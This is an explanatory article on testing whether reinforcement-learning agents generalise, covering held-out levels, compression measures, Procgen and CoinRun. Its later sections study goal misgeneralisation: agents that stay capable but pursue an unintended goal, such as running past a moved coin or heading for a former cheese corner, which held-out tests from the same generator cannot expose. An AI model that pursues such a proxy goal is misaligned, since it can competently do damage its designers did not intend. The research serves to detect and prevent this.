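# Measuring generalisation in artificial agents: test design and what held-out evaluation rewards

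## What it means to test whether an agent generalises

An artificial agent generalises if it does well in situations it did not meet in training. This matters because training cannot cover every situation an agent will face. A robot trained in a simulator has to work in a real kitchen, and a program trained on last year's websites has to work on this year's. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For years, researchers in this field usually trained an agent on a set of video games and reported its score on the same games. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that such a score offers little insight into whether an agent generalises.

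Researchers can measure generalisation in three broad ways. They can test the agent in environments kept out of its training and count its successes, check how well it predicts what will happen next, or count the bits it needs to encode data it has never seen. An agent may do well on one measure and badly on another, so whoever designs the test also decides which abilities it rewards and which an agent can neglect without lowering its score.

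### A maze game

In a simple game, a mouse starts somewhere in a square maze and has to reach a piece of cheese before time runs out. A small program, the generator, builds each maze from a whole number called its *seed*. Seed 17 always yields the same maze, and seed 18 yields another. Cobbe and colleagues built a game of this kind, RandomMazes. Its mazes are 3 to 25 cells on a side, and the player has at most 500 steps and sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it.

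The *environment* is the game, including its rules, walls and cheese. The *agent* is the system that receives observations and chooses actions, and so affects what it observes next. Here, an observation is the 9 × 9 patch, and an action is one step north, south, east or west. Everything outside the patch is *hidden state*, which the agent cannot see but which affects what will happen. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, and a *policy* is the rule that turns a history into the next action. The whole history matters because two corridors can look identical. A mouse that uses only the current patch must do the same thing in both, and may move back and forth between two dead ends until time runs out. Cobbe and colleagues gave their maze agents a network with memory for this reason.

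Many agents today consist of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the *harness*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and where its records go. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the equation agent = model + harness. In the maze, one harness might pass the model only the current patch, while another also draws and sends a map of every cell the mouse has visited. The same model then follows two different policies, so a maze score measures the model and harness together and is weak evidence about the model alone.

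### The gap between old mazes and new ones

Suppose an agent trains on the mazes with seeds 1 to 200 until it reaches the cheese in 90% of them. The testers then run it on 1,000 mazes from other seeds, and it succeeds in 60%. The *generalisation gap* is the difference, 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

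$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the two sets of levels, and $R$ is the average score. Luck moves the test figure a little. With 1,000 new mazes its standard error is about 1.5 points; with 20 it is about 11, and a measured gap of 30 might really be 15.

The gap is easy to misread. An agent that moves at random might find the cheese in 5% of old mazes and 5% of new ones, which gives a gap of zero. If the test mazes are smaller than the training mazes, the gap shrinks even though the agent is no better. An agent that solves 62% of old mazes and 58% of new ones has a gap of only 4 points, yet it solves fewer new mazes than the agent that scores 90% and 60%. Kirk and colleagues allow that a cautious user might still prefer the agent with the smaller gap, since its training score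 better predicts how it will perform later. They advise researchers to look at the test score first and treat the gap as a supplement.

### Rules and memorised routes

Two imaginary mice show why a training score should be reported with a score on new mazes. The first has stored a route for each of the 200 training mazes; it recognises a maze by the opening view and replays the moves. The second keeps its right paw on the wall, which eventually leads to the cheese in any maze without closed loops. Given enough time, both reach the cheese in every training maze, so their training scores are equal. In a new maze, generated from seed 201, the first mouse's stored routes are useless, but the second can still find the cheese by following the wall.

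Real agents can combine general skill with memory of the training mazes. If an agent solves 90% of the training mazes and 60% of new ones, its general skill may solve 60% of each set, while its memory solves three quarters of the training mazes that the skill cannot. Other combinations fit the same scores.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in three kinds of maze containing objects worth positive or negative reward. They used 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training levels and kept a separate pool of seeds for testing. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but test reward varied widely, and agents trained on 10 levels did badly in all three kinds of maze.

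They then made it impossible to learn a rule by randomly flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training levels. The seed fixed the flips, so a level's rewards stayed the same each time an agent returned to it. At a flip probability of one half, nothing an agent learned in one level helped in another, so any success in training had to come from memorisation. Agents trained on small sets of levels still came close to the maximum reward.

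An agent may play a game well without looking at the screen. Zhang and colleagues recall an algorithm named Brute, which searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses and at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Experimenters had tried to detect such strategies by adding noise during evaluation, for instance by occasionally making the game repeat the agent's previous action. In the maze experiments, this noise did not reliably prevent or reveal memorisation, but separate test levels did reveal it.

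### What a test can hold out

The mildest way to test generalisation is to hold out seeds from training. Kirk and colleagues describe what is held out in terms of a *context*, which is a seed, an identifier or a list of settings that fixes one version of an environment for a whole attempt. A test of generalisation is then a choice of contexts for training and for testing. The context can change the starting state (where the walls and the cheese are), the dynamics (how far one step carries the mouse), the observations (the colour of the walls) and the reward (cheese or keys).

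Benchmarks do not cover the four kinds of variation evenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is partly because rearranging or repainting a level is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. As a result, these environments mostly test whether an agent can cope with new layouts and appearances, and they often fail to identify agents that would fail if the physics or the goal changed.

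Testers can also hold out larger things than a level.

| Held out | In the maze game | What the agent can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | New seeds, same generator | Everything except the layout |
| Tasks | Collect all the keys, in the familiar kind of maze | Controls, appearance, ways of exploring |
| Whole environments | A shopping website in place of the maze | Only very general habits and knowledge |
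| Other players | A cat with unfamiliar behaviour, in a familiar maze | The maze and its rules |
| Everything after a date | Mazes that people published after the training data ends | Whatever the new mazes share with older ones |

Moving from new tasks to new environments is a large step. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the two for agents built on language models, because an unseen environment may need different background knowledge and may change both what the agent observes and which actions it can take.

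Testing whether an agent generalises to new players requires a different setup. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent games, agents have unlimited access to the game itself during training and are then tested with players they have never met. The layout and rules are already familiar, so the score depends on how well the agents handle the new players. Kirk and colleagues leave such games out of their survey, although they note that one could treat the other players as part of the environment's dynamics.

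A cut-off date helps protect against *contamination*, which occurs when a test puzzle or a close copy of it was in the training data. Generated mazes hardly have this problem, but language models train on large parts of the public internet, and their testers often cannot list what the training data contained. If a test is contaminated, a good score may again reflect memorisation. Material that first appeared after the training data ends cannot have been in it. The protection is partial, because people republish old puzzles in altered form, and it ends when a later model trains on the newer material.

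### Same source or different source

A test is *in-distribution* if its mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes, with the same settings, and *out-of-distribution* if the source or the settings differ. This distinction applies at every level of the table and determines which wrong rules a test can expose.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese in generated mazes, using a game adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade games with generated levels. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent became good at navigating mazes it had never seen, but when the experimenters put the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The agent would have passed an in-distribution test, because going to the corner reaches the cheese in every maze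 from the training source.

A few exceptions in the training set may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of both training and test mazes, a mouse that always reaches the corner scores about 99% on both, with no gap between them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general form of this. They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there loses the agent real reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and at most a share ε of training levels are distinguishing, some policy that pursues the wrong goal comes within ε of the best possible training score. Training that stops at a nearly optimal policy may therefore produce that one, though the theorem does not establish how often this happens. Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training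 levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so that the agent trains more on the rare mazes. They prove that an idealised version works. In their experiments, the method made the failure less common but did not always remove it.

Out-of-distribution tests differ in how far they depart from the training conditions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulator with two settings, friction and gravity. In training, one setting varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is within what the agent has seen. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary trained policy to get it right without further assumptions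 or prior knowledge.

Seeds offer no such axes, since seed 201 is not "further out" than seed 200. If a seed is the only control, the tester can choose how many mazes to train on and little else, and can't tell whether a failure was caused by the size, the layout or the position of the cheese. The survey therefore recommends environments that generate the detail from a seed but let the experimenter control the important settings.

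### First attempt or practice

A *zero-shot* test scores an agent's first attempt at an unseen environment, with no practice there and no data from it in advance. The agent may still use what it observes during the attempt, because a policy acts on the whole history. For example, a mouse may remember a dead end and avoid it ten steps later. Other tests let the agent try the same environment repeatedly, or even train on it for a while, and measure *adaptation*, the improvement during the test itself. The Sonic benchmark, an earlier benchmark described by Cobbe and colleagues, let agents train for a further million time steps on the test levels of a *Sonic the Hedgehog* game.

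Whether a test allows practice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one mouse solves 60% of new mazes on its first visit and never improves, while another solves 40% on its first visit but draws a map and solves 90% on its third. A zero-shot test ranks the first mouse higher and rewards habits it had before the test. A test that allows practice ranks the second mouse higher and makes exploring a maze on the first visit worth the lost time.

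### Prediction and code length

So far we have scored the agent on its actions. We can instead score its predictions by stopping it before each step and asking, for example, whether the next patch will show a wall or an opening if the mouse goes north. The agent answers with probabilities, and the usual penalty is *log loss*. If the agent gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3, and 1/1024 gives 10. If it gave that outcome a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

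The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If an opening appears three times in four, a predictor that gives it a probability of 3/4 has an average penalty of 0.81 bits per step. One that always answers 1/2 averages 1 bit. An overconfident predictor that gives 99% does even worse, averaging 1.67 bits, because the penalty is so large when the opening doesn't appear.

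These bits are also the length of a message. Let the mouse take three steps, and let the predictor give what then happens the probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The costs are 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits, and the log loss, which is the average, is 2 bits per step. The probability of the whole sequence is the product, 1/64, and $-\log_2(1/64)$ is again 6. *Arithmetic coding* turns that number into an actual code:

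1. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces as wide as the probabilities that the predictor gives to the possible next observations.
2. The observation that occurs selects one piece. The sender cuts this piece in the proportions of the next forecast, and carries on in the same way.
3. After three steps the remaining piece is 1/64 wide. The sender transmits a binary fraction, some six to eight digits long, that points into it.
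4. A receiver with the same predictor, who also knows the mouse's actions, makes the same cuts and reads off the observations.

Minimising log loss therefore minimises the size of the compressed data, as Delétang and colleagues (2023) stress for language models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The rounding at the end adds at most 2 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proved that every good compressor contains a good predictor if the compressor is *monotone*, meaning that its codes keep the alphabetical order of the inputs. Without that condition, a good compressor need not contain a good predictor, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The maze game suggests how this could happen. If each record of play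 ended with the seed, and the generator were as unpredictable as a good cipher, a compressor could store only the seed and rebuild the rest from it. A predictor working from the start of the record would have to forecast the walls before it reached the seed, when the seed could no longer help. Prediction and compression are therefore exactly equivalent for codes built from step-by-step forecasts, but not for every compression method.

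Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that the bits describing the model strictly belong in the total, because the receiver needs the model to decode the data. The *description length* is the number of bits for the model plus the number for the data encoded with its help. It can tell the two mice apart without testing them on new mazes. A list of 200 routes of 100 steps each, at 2 bits per step, takes 40,000 bits, whereas a short program can state the wall rule. The model's size matters less on unseen mazes, because stored routes don't shorten the encoding there.

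Success is different from both prediction and code length, however. A mouse that stays in a dead end can predict its next observation perfectly but will never eat, while the wall-following mouse gets its cheese without predicting anything. Log loss also depends on which history the predictor is scored on, and when the environment responds to actions, someone has to choose that history.

### The shortest possible description

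The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops, on a chosen reference computer. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. A thousand mazes of 25 × 25 cells take 625,000 bits to write out cell by cell, at one bit for wall or floor. A program that runs their generator on seeds 1 to 1,000 reproduces them all, and it is only a few bits longer than the generator itself. Most objects can't be shortened this way. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than 10 bits shorter than themselves.

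The choice of computer changes the complexity of a string $x$ by at most a constant, because a program in one language runs in another once a translator is added in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on $x$. The constant is negligible for long data but can dominate the complexity of a short string, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi regard a statement that one particular string has complexity 37, say, as not very meaningful. Several later proposals still use this notion of complexity, including the universal intelligence measure, which gives more weight to environments with short programs.

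No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints $x$, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without printing anything. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) presents Turing's argument that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. If such a method existed, we could use it to build a program that takes a program's number, runs forever if that program would stop when given its own number, and stops otherwise. Given its own number, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the method cannot exist.

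We can still approximate $K(x)$ from above by running all programs side by side for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints $x$. This length never increases and eventually reaches $K(x)$, but no general method can tell us when it has. In practice, researchers compress the data with an ordinary compressor such as gzip, or with a trained predictor and arithmetic coding, and count the output bits. That count plus the length of the decoder is an upper bound on the data's complexity, and a better compressor may tighten it.

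## Unseen levels from the same generator: CoinRun and Procgen

Until about 2018, most researchers tested game-playing agents on the same games they had trained them on. Their main benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. They wanted to find out whether a single learning method could master many different games from the pixels alone, so it was enough to train a new agent on each game and report its score there. The games differ greatly from one another, but within one game an agent sees nearly the same screens over and over, which makes memorisation easy.

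Researchers also had few levels to hold out, because people design the levels of commercial games by hand. The Sonic benchmark set some levels aside for testing, but Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggled to generalise from the few training levels, which made progress hard to measure.

Testing on the training levels also influenced which methods people used. Techniques to reduce memorisation were routine in image recognition, where a separate test set is standard, but were seldom used in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues remark that this is presumably because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

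### CoinRun

CoinRun avoids the shortage by generating its levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin is at the far right, beyond saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image centred on the character. The coin is the only reward, and a level ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A seed determines everything else, including the level's length, obstacles and difficulty.

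Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Eight had between 100 and 16,000 training levels. The ninth got a new level at every attempt, about two million in all. Each agent played for 256 million steps, so agents with fewer levels saw each one more often. The researchers then counted how many unseen levels each agent solved on its first attempt. They ran the experiment with two image-processing networks, a small three-layer one from earlier work on Atari and a deeper one from a system named IMPALA.

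| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Deeper network: training levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| A new one each time | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

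With 100 training levels, the gap between training and test scores is about 33 points for both networks. Closing it takes thousands of levels, far more than earlier studies of transfer had used. The deeper network closes it with fewer levels, but has no advantage at 100, where both networks can memorise the whole training set. The small network's gap closes partly because its training score falls by ten points as levels are added.

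Even the 67% overstates the agents' ability. In a later version of CoinRun, an agent that trained without seeing the screen collected about half the coins on the hard setting, presumably because running and jumping to the right often works.

Agents needed even more training levels to generalise in RandomMazes, the game with the 9 × 9 view. Those trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, agents solved 99% and 87%, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000. Agents in this game have to remember where they have been, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the agents' type of memory network generalises poorly.

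A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over a larger level. Its training score fell from 14.0 with 100 training levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. In image recognition, training scores usually just fall as the data grow. The proposed explanation is that a large set contains many easy levels, where an agent can learn skills that help it with the hard ones.

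### Larger networks, regularisation and noise

Having a gap to measure, the experimenters could try to shrink it. They fixed the training set at 500 levels and borrowed four techniques from image recognition:

- *L2 regularisation* penalises large weights in the network.
- *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units during training.
- *Data augmentation* here covers random rectangles of the picture with random colours.
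- *Batch normalisation* rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch of data.

All four methods improved generalisation, though dropout helped less than L2. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, so they may all address the same problem. A still larger IMPALA network also did better on new levels, but further increases in size brought smaller gains.

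Randomness helped more than any of these. One variant sometimes replaced the agent's choice with a random action during training, and another added a bonus to the training objective for keeping the agent's choices varied. Both raised the score on new levels by a similar amount. The comparison with L2 isn't quite even, because these agents trained for 512 million steps and the ones with L2 for 256 million. Zhang and colleagues had found that noise didn't reliably prevent memorisation in their mazes, and Cobbe and colleagues expect its benefit to vary a lot between games.

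### Sixteen games

One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about learning methods. In 2019 the same group released Procgen, a suite of sixteen games including CoinRun. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In FruitBot, a robot steers through gaps in walls, picks up fruit and avoids everything else. In Plunder, every shot at a pirate ship also uses up time on the clock. The seed controls layouts, the timing of enemies, artwork and backgrounds. All sixteen games use the same picture size and 15 actions, so one network design can learn any of them, but researchers train a separate agent for each game.

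The standard test gives the agent 500 training levels and 200 million steps on the hard setting, or 200 levels and 25 million steps on the easy one. It then samples test levels from the whole generator. To average over games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average score, $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable score, and $R_{\min}$ is the score an agent reaches after training with the picture blanked out. A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so $R_{\max}$ is 10, and on the hard setting $R_{\min}$ is 5. An agent that gets the coin in 80% of levels averages 8 points, which gives a normalised score of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6.

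Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all sixteen games, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The standard training set of 500 levels is near the point where agents begin to generalise at all. The benchmark therefore favours methods that learn a lot from few levels, and a lab can't improve its score by generating more.

Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the old way of testing by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agent always began at level one, moved on when it succeeded and started over when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the experimenters then put levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Atari agents from that period could have failed in a similar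 way without it showing in their scores.

Larger networks did better here too. Doubling or quadrupling the channels in each layer of the IMPALA network sped up learning and raised scores on new levels, while the small Atari network almost completely failed to learn.

Researchers can tune a method to the sixteen public Procgen games, so a 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), added four unpublished ones. The organisers trained and scored each submission on these games. This tests whether a learning method works on an unfamiliar game, but the agent still trains on that game before it is scored.

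### Procgen after 2020

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) keeps the protocol's numbers of levels and steps, and describes significant gaps for PPO in all sixteen games. By 2025 researchers were also using the games to try out ideas with little compute, under settings of their own. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each, for only 150,000 steps, and scored every agent on 500 unseen levels. They then trained a second network to predict that score from the agent's weights alone, for instance from their average and variance in each layer. When they added the predicted score to the training objective of new agents, they report, those agents generalised better than ordinary PPO agents. Scores from this setup can't be ranked alongside results from the standard test, which uses over a thousand times as many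 steps.

These agents are all small networks that learn one game from scratch. Their generalisation gaps are weak evidence about agents built on large language models, which start a new game with knowledge learned elsewhere.

### What no seed changes

An agent that does well on unseen Procgen levels has to cope with new layouts, colours and backgrounds, but it can neglect whatever the generator keeps constant. In every CoinRun level, saws kill, jumps have the same height and the coin gives the same reward. An agent could therefore learn these rules once, store them in its weights, and fail as soon as any of them changed. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 address this directly with private games whose rules the agent must discover. Procgen's designers also kept the need for memory low, apart from optional variants, to isolate other difficulties.

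Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) show how badly this can go with Atari agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, they changed familiar games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Most of the changes should make a game easier, or at least no harder. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, but in the altered version it stands still whenever the ball is flying towards the agent, which should make it easier to beat. The table gives scores for two kinds of agent, both trained only on the original games.

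| Game and change | PPO agent: before → after | IMPALA agent: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars have stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
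| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The Pong result suggests that the PPO agent had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. That works in every game of ordinary Pong, so testing on the original could not have exposed it. New colours hardly affected agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance.

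For comparison, about 130 people each played one of 15 games and one variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because they always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, and could keep learning during it, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The Kangaroo result could also be read differently, since the agents had specialised in punching monkeys for points and the change removed the monkeys. Still, the humans' practice can't explain why an agent's score falls by nearly a hundred points when a boxer is red.

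The Atari agents saw only one version of each game during training, so they had no incentive to learn to ignore a boxer's colour. Procgen varies colours within each game, which gives its agents some incentive to ignore them. But it never varies a game's rules, so its agents, like the Atari agents, have no incentive to learn to handle rule changes.

### Making sure that test levels are new

Held-out levels are only useful if they differ from the training levels in a way that matters. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) found that an agent can pass some popular tests by reusing recorded actions, so passing them is not evidence of generalisation. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and researchers often test it by starting the same task from a new random state. In MountainCar, the agent has to rock a small car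 back and forth until it gets up a hill. They recorded one expert run and replayed its actions blindly from 100 new starting states. The average score was −104.9, and the task counts as solved at −110 or higher. In Hopper, where the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and copied the expert's action. This scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536.

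Different seeds don't guarantee different levels either. A 3 × 3 grid of rooms allows only 192 mazes without closed loops, so 200 seeds must produce at least one maze twice. Gavenski and Rodrigues therefore built Labyrinth, a maze environment that computes a fingerprint of each maze's walls and rejects any maze already used in the training, validation or test set. It can also list every solution of a maze and the best action in every position, so a researcher can see where an agent goes wrong.

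After training on 100 mazes of 5 × 5 tiles, six imitation methods solved between 4% and 75% of those mazes and at most 5% of the test mazes. The simplest method, which learns to copy the expert's action for each picture, solved 2% of the test mazes. It reached 34% with ten times as much training and 53% with a larger image network, and solved all the training mazes in both cases. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that the methods match pictures and don't learn to navigate. The results fit that conclusion, but the low test scores may also be partly due to the very small training set. Even with 1,000 training mazes, the CoinRun group's maze agents had a gap of 24 points between training and test.

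Labyrinth's fingerprints prove that the mazes have different walls, but not that they have different solutions, since two small mazes can share the same path to the goal. In the mazes used for these results, the agent always starts at the lower left and the goal is always at the upper right. An agent that looks for the goal and one that only heads for the upper right corner would therefore get the same score on every test maze, however carefully the software separates the training mazes from the test mazes.

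### The moved coin

CoinRun has the same property, because its coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues, whose maze agent ran to the corner where the cheese used to be, trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, enough to rule out ordinary memorisation as the main problem. The agents reliably reached the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

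Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple script that always moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%, so the agent got nearly all of its coins by running into them on its way rather than by looking for them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also checked this by making the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed.

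A little variety in training had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. This is surprising because an agent that hits 55% of the moved coins by accident loses only 45% of 2%, or about 0.9%, of the training reward. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went on to find coins in every part of it. Varied placement had less effect in the maze. There the experimenters let the cheese appear in a growing region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

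Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralisation* as what happens when an agent remains capable outside its training distribution but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a chasm shows a failure of capability instead. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents.

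They also propose a calculation to tell the two apart. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for a goal, and the calculation averages over all the goals it might have. In the second, the agent is a device that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The better explanation gives the path a higher probability, or equivalently a shorter code. In a small grid world, paths to the goal's former location had code lengths of 14 units under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Paths that imitated a memorised route, with random wandering elsewhere, had code lengths of 72 and 69, so the device explanation was better for them. The experimenters scripted these paths themselves, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

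Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task with a little extra training or prompting. Otherwise they would count the case as a failure of capability.

### Equal scores for different aims

If two agents with different aims earn the same reward on every level of a test, we can't distinguish them by their held-out scores, and adding more levels from the same generator wouldn't help.

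Including a few test levels with the coin out of place helps only if their results are reported separately. Suppose the coin is out of place in 20 of 1,000 test levels. An agent that seeks the coin and solves 95% of all levels gets about 19 of those 20 coins, while an equally skilled agent that just runs to the end of the level gets perhaps 11. That gap is clear on the 20 levels, but it changes the total score by less than one percentage point, which could easily be luck.

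Language models can have the same problem. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks the user for the missing values in an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 and then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" If an expression has two unknowns, a model that asks only for missing values behaves the same way as one that always asks at least one question before answering, so Gopher would have scored full marks on a test of a thousand new expressions with two unknowns.

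The CoinRun agent arguably made no mistake, because nothing in its training indicated that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level, and "run to the right" fits the evidence just as well. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this, and another of their experiments shows the same ambiguity. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of the time in 102 trials). Whether that is an error depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which only the designer knows. The fault therefore lies in the training setup rather than the agent, but knowing this doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the agent. If the training levels leave the goal open, the learning algorithm's tendencies determine which goal the agent learns, and a test with the same ambiguity can't reveal which one it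 is.

### Finding and preventing the wrong goal

Inspecting an agent's network can give a misleading picture of what the agent will do. PPO trains a second component, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave their critic images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was much higher near the end of the level. This suggests that the agent was trying to reach the end wall. But when they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far, away from the spot the critic rated highest. Similarly, maps of the pixels that most influence the Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. Only a change to the opponent's behaviour exposed the shortcut.

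Changing the environment is the more reliable method, but the tester has to know what to change. In this case, someone had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. Preventing the problem through more varied training also requires knowing what to vary. Moving the coin in 2% of levels largely removes the problem, but the designer has to think of moving the coin rather than, say, repainting the walls. The adversarial training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues relies less on the designer's foresight because it selects the levels where the agent does worst, but it can only choose among levels that the generator can produce.

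Armstrong and colleagues, who work partly at the company Aligned AI, used the agent's own exploration to find the ambiguity. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared what it saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate goals, one matching "get to the right" and the other "get the coin". A person could then pick the intended goal by looking at one typical picture for each. After further training on that goal, the agent got 71.7% of the moved coins, compared with 65.4% when nobody chose and it pursued the average of both goals. The algorithm is proprietary and the results cover a single game. The 71.7% also isn't directly comparable with the standard agent's 59.1%, because Armstrong's agent had practised on levels with moved coins before the test, while the standard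 agent was encountering them for the first time.

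## Tests that allow practice: XLand and Earthborne Rangers

An agent trained on a limited set of levels can't always tell what a new level requires, but it can often find out by trying something and watching the result. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that the best policy for unseen levels can therefore be one that ordinary training doesn't encourage, even if the agent gets only one attempt.

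### Two doors

Suppose a mouse plays a game in which every level has two doors and a picture on the wall, and the picture determines which door has cheese behind it. The mouse sees everything, so the game has no hidden state. Opening the wrong door wastes a step, and the door closes again. The attempt ends when the mouse finds the cheese or has opened ten doors. During training, the mouse learns the right door for every training picture. In new levels, its guess from the picture is right 70% of the time.

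| Policy | Wasted steps, training level | Wasted steps, new level |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the door that the picture suggests | 0 | 3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1 | 1 |
| At every step, open the suggested door with probability 60%, otherwise the other | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Open the suggested door, and switch if it is wrong | 0 | 0.3 |

The first policy wastes all ten steps in 30% of new levels, an average of 3 steps per level. The last wastes one step in those levels, an average of 0.3. Both are perfect in training, where the mouse always guesses right and so has no reason to learn to switch. A mouse without memory can't switch, so its best option is to randomise. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best proportions, which follow the square roots of the probabilities, here √0.7 to √0.3, or roughly 60 to 40.

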